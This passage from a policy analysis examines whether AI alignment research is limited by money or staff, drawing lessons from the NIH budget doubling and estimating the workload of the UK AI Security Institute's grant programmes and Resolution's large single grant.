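The balance between money and good projects can also shift quickly. *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, a 2023 forum post, reported that private funders had been able to support every project they found promising and still have money left. Within a month or two, one grant round received far more applications that met a basic standard than it could fund, and a second fund ran short. The post relied mostly on word of mouth, but if it was roughly right, the shift came from a change in available money, since the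 number of good researchers can hardly have changed much in two months. An estimate of unmet demand from November 2025 may therefore be a poor guide to the position a year later.

### What happened when the NIH budget doubled

The best-studied case of rapid growth in research funding is NIH, the US medical research agency, whose budget rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. A group in Congress had first proposed doubling the budget over ten years, but the government did it in five. Freeman and Van Reenen put the increase at 66% after adjusting for the rising cost of biomedical research. The budget had grown by about 9% a year between 1970 and 1998, according to *The writing on the wall*, and it grew by close to 15% a year during the doubling.

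NIH had no trouble spending the money. The table shows what happened to new proposals for its R01 grants, using NIH figures cited by Freeman and Van Reenen. Dollar amounts are not adjusted for inflation.

| | 1997 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 14,814 | 18,738 | 22,150 |
| Awards | 3,476 | 4,526 | 3,612 |
| Success rate | 23.5% | 24.2% | 16.3% |
| Average award | $217,000 | $345,000 | $360,000 |
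| Proposals per award winner | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

Between 1997 and 2003 the total value of new R01 awards doubled, but their number rose by only 30%. The rest of the increase came from larger awards, partly because of inflation. A larger award may buy better work or much the same work at a higher price. If the number of scientists can't rise quickly, extra money tends to raise their pay at first, and the amount of research grows only when the higher pay attracts new people.

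The steady success rate doesn't show that the quality of proposals held up. NIH regarded about 25% as the right share to fund, so it would have made more awards as applications rose even if the average proposal was worse.

Freeman and Van Reenen found little sign of a jump in output. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories kept growing after 1999, but no faster than before, and biology and medicine did not gain a larger share of the country's scientific papers. This is weak evidence against the doubling, because counting papers misses improvements in quality and nobody knows what would have happened without the money. Twenty years later, Sampat called the effects "mixed, at best" in *Doubling Down* (2023).

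Biomedical scientists take years to train, so American universities could not produce many more by 2003. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* cites research which found that the rapid rise in postdocs came largely from people who had earned their PhDs in other countries and often came for temporary posts. The number of permanent faculty jobs did not rise to match.

### Why the end of the boom did so much damage

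Congress nearly froze NIH's budget after 2003, and by 2007 it was worth about 11% less in real terms than in 2004. NIH made a fifth fewer new R01 awards in 2006 than in 2003, while proposals rose by 18%.

Researchers wrote more proposals when their chances of winning got worse. Freeman and Van Reenen explain this with a simple model in which each scientist wants one grant and may submit up to two proposals. The best scientists submit only one because they expect to win. When awards become scarcer, some of them lose that confidence and submit a second as insurance. Applications therefore rise because money is short, and a funder would be wrong to take the increase as a sign of growing capacity.

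The freeze was a political choice, but a fast expansion causes trouble even when nobody cuts the budget. Freeman and Van Reenen use a standard formula for a stock that wears out:

K<sub>t</sub> = I<sub>t</sub> + (1 − δ)K<sub>t−1</sub>

Here K<sub>t</sub> is the number of researchers this year, K<sub>t−1</sub> is the number last year, I<sub>t</sub> is the number of newcomers and δ is the share of researchers who leave each year. A hypothetical field of 500 researchers that loses a tenth of them every year needs 50 newcomers a year to stay the same size. To grow to 1,000 researchers in a single year, it needs 550 newcomers. After that it needs only 100 a year to stay at 1,000, so more than four-fifths of the entry-level jobs disappear even though the field has kept all its funding.

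If the same field doubles over five years instead, it takes in 150 newcomers in the first year, rising to 190 in the fifth, and then drops to 100, a much smaller fall than on the faster path. The slower path is also less disruptive overall if disruption rises faster than the size of the change, as Freeman and Van Reenen assume. In their example, opening five laboratories at once is likely to be more than five times as disruptive as opening one.

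At NIH, much of the harm fell on young researchers who had trained during the boom, and the effect lasted. *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding* reports that about 60,000 people applied for research project grants in the five years ending in 2003, and nearly 90,000 in the five years ending in 2015. The number who won at least one grant stayed at about 27,500, so the share of applicants who succeeded fell from about 46% to 31%.

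### Differences between NIH and alignment research

NIH was already very large in 1998. The £27 million awarded by the Alignment Project is less than 0.3% of the $13 billion that NIH added to its annual budget. A small field can grow several times over by drawing a few people from large fields such as machine learning, economics and statistics. Biomedical research could not grow this way on the same scale. In that respect, the NIH case understates how much more money alignment research could use.

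The NIH comparison is too optimistic in other ways. Congress doubled the NIH budget over five years, whereas a tenfold increase in alignment grants in one or two years would be a far larger shock. NIH could also rely on thousands of established laboratories and on reviewers who broadly knew what good biomedical research looked like.

The case for slow growth also depends on results being worth about as much later as they are now. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a shorter article by the same two economists in Issues in Science and Technology, accepts that a sharp increase is sometimes better. Alignment may be such a case if its results will matter most in the next few years. A ministry that believed this could reasonably accept some waste, though it would still have to find people able to do the work immediately.

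Private money may already be producing a faster boom than the one at NIH. The estimates in the *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Many of them are guesses, some of the money is counted twice, and Coefficient Giving's figure for 2025 covers only its public grants, so the true growth is probably smaller. Even so, a doubling within one year seems plausible.

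Stan reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. Only part of that would go to AI safety, and Stan points out that funding for independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on those companies' market value. A fall in share prices could cut research budgets just as a large group of new researchers finished training.

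A government could help most by keeping its funding steady. Freeman and Van Reenen suggest adding a little to each grant for the university to hold in reserve, so that it can support researchers if funding later falls. This is not possible with AISI's grants because AISI pays in arrears, which leaves the host nothing to save.

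## Did a shortage of staff limit the programmes?

Even with enough money and good projects, a government needs staff to read applications, advise applicants and monitor grants. AISI has not published how much staff time its programmes took, but its timetables and application counts allow a rough estimate.

### How much work the selection took

For the systemic safety grants, the research councils recruited outside reviewers through an open survey. According to UKRI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants Programme* (2024), volunteers would score applications between 28 November and 5 December 2024, starting two days after the deadline, and each would need about three hours. More than 150 people took part, so the first review would have taken about 450 hours, or an hour and a half for each of the 300 applications. If three people read each application, each reader would have had half an hour for it.

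The Alignment Project relied instead on AISI's own researchers, including Irving. They had about a week to read the short first-stage forms. Those who became research sponsors would then help the shortlisted teams and typically hold monthly calls with the winners. The table assumes half an hour for each first-stage form, three hours a week for each shortlisted team and three hours a month for each winner. Only the three hours per reviewer in the first row is an official figure.

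| Task | Who did it | Amount of work | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic grants, first review | Outside reviewers | 150 people for 3 hours each | 450 hours |
| Alignment Project, first review | AISI researchers | 800 forms at 30 minutes each | 400 hours |
| Alignment Project, help with full proposals | AISI researchers | 101 teams at 12 hours each over four weeks | About 1,200 hours |
| Alignment Project, calls and reports | AISI researchers | 60 projects at 3 hours a month | 180 hours a month |

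The first review of applications to the Alignment Project would have taken 11 people, each working 37.5 hours, the whole of the planned week. Having a second person read every form would have doubled the work. Helping the shortlisted teams would then have taken eight people four weeks, and monitoring the winners takes just over one person full-time.

The AI Security Institute has recruited over 100 technical staff, so it could have found 11 people to read applications, but some of them may not have known much about alignment. It has not published the size of its alignment team. Applications opened six weeks before the deadline, so the team could have started reading before then, though most people probably applied close to the deadline.

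A programme ten times as large, with the same design and average grant, would be much harder to run. AISI would need about 80 sponsors for four weeks to help 1,010 shortlisted teams, and then 11 people working full-time to follow 600 projects. The difficulty would be finding 80 people who could improve an alignment proposal and persuading them to stop their own research for a month. Paying them would be a minor problem. In the actual programme, reading the forms, sponsoring the shortlist and following the winners for a year would have cost AISI about £226,000 at an assumed £60 an hour, less than 1% of the £27 million.

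Larger grants would ease any shortage of staff because there would be fewer projects to monitor. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) could spend £27 million on 27 projects at £1 million each or on 540 projects at £50,000 each. AISI planned to match its monitoring to the size and length of each project, but a £1 million project hardly needs 20 times as many monitoring calls as a £50,000 one.

### Borrowed reviewers or in-house experts

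Neither programme's planned timetable was clearly faster. The systemic projects were due to start ten weeks after the application deadline. Alignment Project winners were due to hear within eight to ten weeks and start by week 14 at the latest. The Alignment Project's results came out much later than planned, but the coalition was also raising money in those months, so the delay is weak evidence of a staff shortage.

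Outside reviewers suited the systemic call because no AISI team of a realistic size could have covered subjects as varied as courts, telecoms networks and wearable devices. AISI and the research councils had expected many applications and could recruit more reviewers from universities, businesses and charities as interest grew. Far fewer people outside AISI can judge whether a new idea in learning theory would help with alignment. AISI's researchers had the right knowledge for the alignment call, but their number was limited.

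Most of the extra staff time in the Alignment Project went on advising applicants. By the estimate above, sponsors spent three times as long helping applicants as reading their first forms. This may have been worthwhile if it turned an economist's promising idea into a useful alignment project. A funder that wanted to save time could advise only newcomers to the field, since experienced alignment researchers need less help from a sponsor.

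Following up on the systemic grants probably took less staff time per project. AISI and EPSRC programme officers kept in touch with the grantees, who also had to present their work to one another at regular meetings. One meeting with 20 teams requires fewer staff hours than 20 separate calls, though each team gets less advice.

The Challenge Fund also used sponsors but spread the work out. It received over a hundred applications in three months, or about eight a week, which is much easier to handle than 800 forms after a single deadline. Even so, the UK AI Security Institute reported that potential applicants wanted a clearer and faster process. Its June 2025 update did not announce a shorter timetable.

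The Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project also overlapped. Under the AI Security Institute's timetable, the last Challenge Fund applicants could have waited until October for a decision, when the Alignment Project's sponsors were working with their 101 teams. It is unclear whether anyone had to work on both funds at once, because the Challenge Fund also covered subjects such as misuse and different researchers may have handled it.

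Funders can also use applicants as reviewers. The UK government's *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* (2026), written for researchers seeking time on Britain's public AI supercomputers, requires each applicant to review up to five rival applications within three to four weeks. If all 800 Alignment Project applicants had reviewed five applications each, every application could have had five reviewers, and the number of reviewers would have grown with the number of applications.

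Having applicants review each other's applications would have suited the Alignment Project badly. AISI had deliberately invited people who were new to alignment, so many of the reviewers would have known little about it. They would also have been scoring their competitors. Applicants' reviews might still be good enough to screen out the weakest applications, which would leave AISI's researchers more time for the rest.

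### What happened to the second round

When the UK AI Security Institute announced the winners in February 2026, it said applications for the next round would open that summer.

In May, Irving announced that he was leaving AISI. He wrote in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons, would start a non-profit for alignment research and planned to continue advising AISI. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI, he again cited family reasons and said the move was better for his partner.

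The non-profit launched in June as Sequent and is now called Resolution. Three of its seven founders came from AISI: Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau. The other four came from Timaeus, a research group that studies alignment using singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn. More researchers from AISI's alignment team were joining, but Resolution did not say how many. Its launch announcement described the Alignment Project as a £30 million fund, slightly more than AISI's own figure.

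By August, AISI had said on its website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason and had not announced a new call by early December.

The second round may have disappeared because the people who ran the first one had left, but the order of events is poor evidence for that. The coalition had promised most or all of its £27 million in the first round and may not have raised enough for another. AISI may also have wanted to see some results before inviting more applications, or ministers may have changed its priorities. AISI still expected to run academic grants after the departures, so it evidently thought it could run some kind of programme.

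The departures could also affect existing grants. The UK government had promised winners continuing mentorship from AISI's leading scientists. If any of those who left were sponsors, the teams they sponsored will have needed new ones partway through a project. AISI has not said how many teams, if any, this affected.

There is better evidence that AISI struggles to recruit senior researchers. Irving told 80,000 Hours that AISI finds it much easier to hire strong junior people, who sometimes need advice from more experienced colleagues. Sponsoring a professor's proposal requires a senior researcher. *Current openings at AI Security Institute* invites expressions of interest in a research director post and advertises for an alignment workstream lead. These are research jobs, so filling them would help with grants only if the recruits had time to read proposals.

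Irving wrote that friction with the rest of government had in many ways fallen during his time at AISI, and he called the job his favourite so far. He did not blame working conditions for his departure. He gave the same account months later, which is some evidence that he was not just being polite about an employer he was leaving and would continue to advise.

By the end of the first round, at least, money seems to have been a tighter limit than staff, since Irving was still appealing to donors after his team had reviewed the applications. More people to read applications might still have helped at the first stage.

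### One grant of $160 million

Resolution later announced a $160 million grant (about £120 million) from Coefficient Giving, its only funder at the start. The grant is more than four times what the Alignment Project awarded to 60 projects. Coefficient Giving promised $108 million as a base and made the other $52 million conditional on Resolution's success in hiring and its need for compute.

| | Alignment Project, first round | Resolution |
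|---|---|---|
| Sum | Over £27 million | About £81 million, plus £39 million with conditions |
| Recipients | 60 projects | One organisation, with a small budget for grants to others |
| Time taken | 23 weeks from the application deadline to the announcement | Six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation |

Coefficient Giving took six weeks, less time than the Alignment Project, but it had a much simpler job. It had to judge one plan from a team with a long public record, whereas AISI had to compare hundreds of teams, many of them new to the subject, and pay out public money through a process open to anyone eligible.

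The base grant alone would pay for 180 projects at AISI's average of £450,000 each, almost twice the number on the shortlist. Like Redwood Research's grant, it places a lot of money at once, but it is too early to know whether Resolution can use it well.

Coefficient Giving seems to have had similar doubts, since it held back about a third of the money. Making part of a grant conditional means the funder doesn't have to guess how fast an organisation can grow. A ministry could do the same by promising a large grant and releasing the later part only after the first good people have joined.

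Resolution wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, but it also plans to spend heavily on computing so that AI systems can do much of the research. It initially hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million, and wants to raise at least ten times as much if this approach works. Automation could therefore make it possible to use much more funding without a matching increase in the number of researchers.

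Irving argues that alignment theory is a good place to try automation because a computer can check a proof. An AI system can attempt thousands of proofs, and nobody has to read the ones that fail the check. But a valid proof is useful only if its assumptions resemble a real AI system, and checking that still takes judgement. Resolution says it isn't confident automation will work in time, partly because errors of judgement can be hard to catch. A shortage of experienced researchers could still limit the work even with unlimited computing.

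### One large organisation or many small grants

Resolution's main argument for size is that different areas of alignment research depend on one another. In debate, for example, a proposed training method, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. A game theorist might show that honesty is the best strategy for both systems once they play well enough. A learning theorist would then need to work out whether ordinary training gets them to that point, because the first result would be of little use if it didn't. Two separate grants could produce a good paper on each question without connecting the results. If the researchers share ideas only every six months and superintelligence is a few years away, they have very few chances to make that connection.

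A large organisation can also share costs across its teams. AI companies may refuse to give outsiders their most advanced models without strong security, which a professor with a £450,000 grant could hardly afford. Engineers who build tools for automated research can serve every team in the organisation. A short-staffed funder also has only one agreement to manage.

However, a mistaken view at the top could affect all of Resolution's research. It plans to give its research directors a lot of freedom over hiring and direction, but they all report to Irving. The Alignment Project's 60 teams have separate leaders and don't need to agree on what matters. Irving himself makes a good case for variety in *Reflections on AISI*. He argues that safety teams at AI companies pursue a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink, and that many independent organisations might find strategies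 that work.

Small grants can also reach people who would never join Resolution. A statistician in Alberta, for example, can use a grant to spend part of her time on alignment without giving up her post or her students. Resolution employs people remotely, but it is building a large office in Berkeley and wants full-time staff.

The strongest reason to keep funding universities is that a grant long enough to support a doctoral student adds a new researcher to the field. Resolution says a shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams is one of the bottlenecks to using the available money. It admits that it may worsen the shortage by recruiting the same people, and it has no current plans to hire early-career researchers who need a lot of mentoring. It also pays well above the norm for universities and non-profits. Some of its growth will therefore come from people who already worked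 on alignment elsewhere, as its founders did at AISI and Timaeus.

Resolution could support some of this work from its small grants budget, which it plans to spend on good alignment research elsewhere and on shared services that the field depends on. It may make more grants later. If it awards them through open calls, it will also need experienced people to read the applications.
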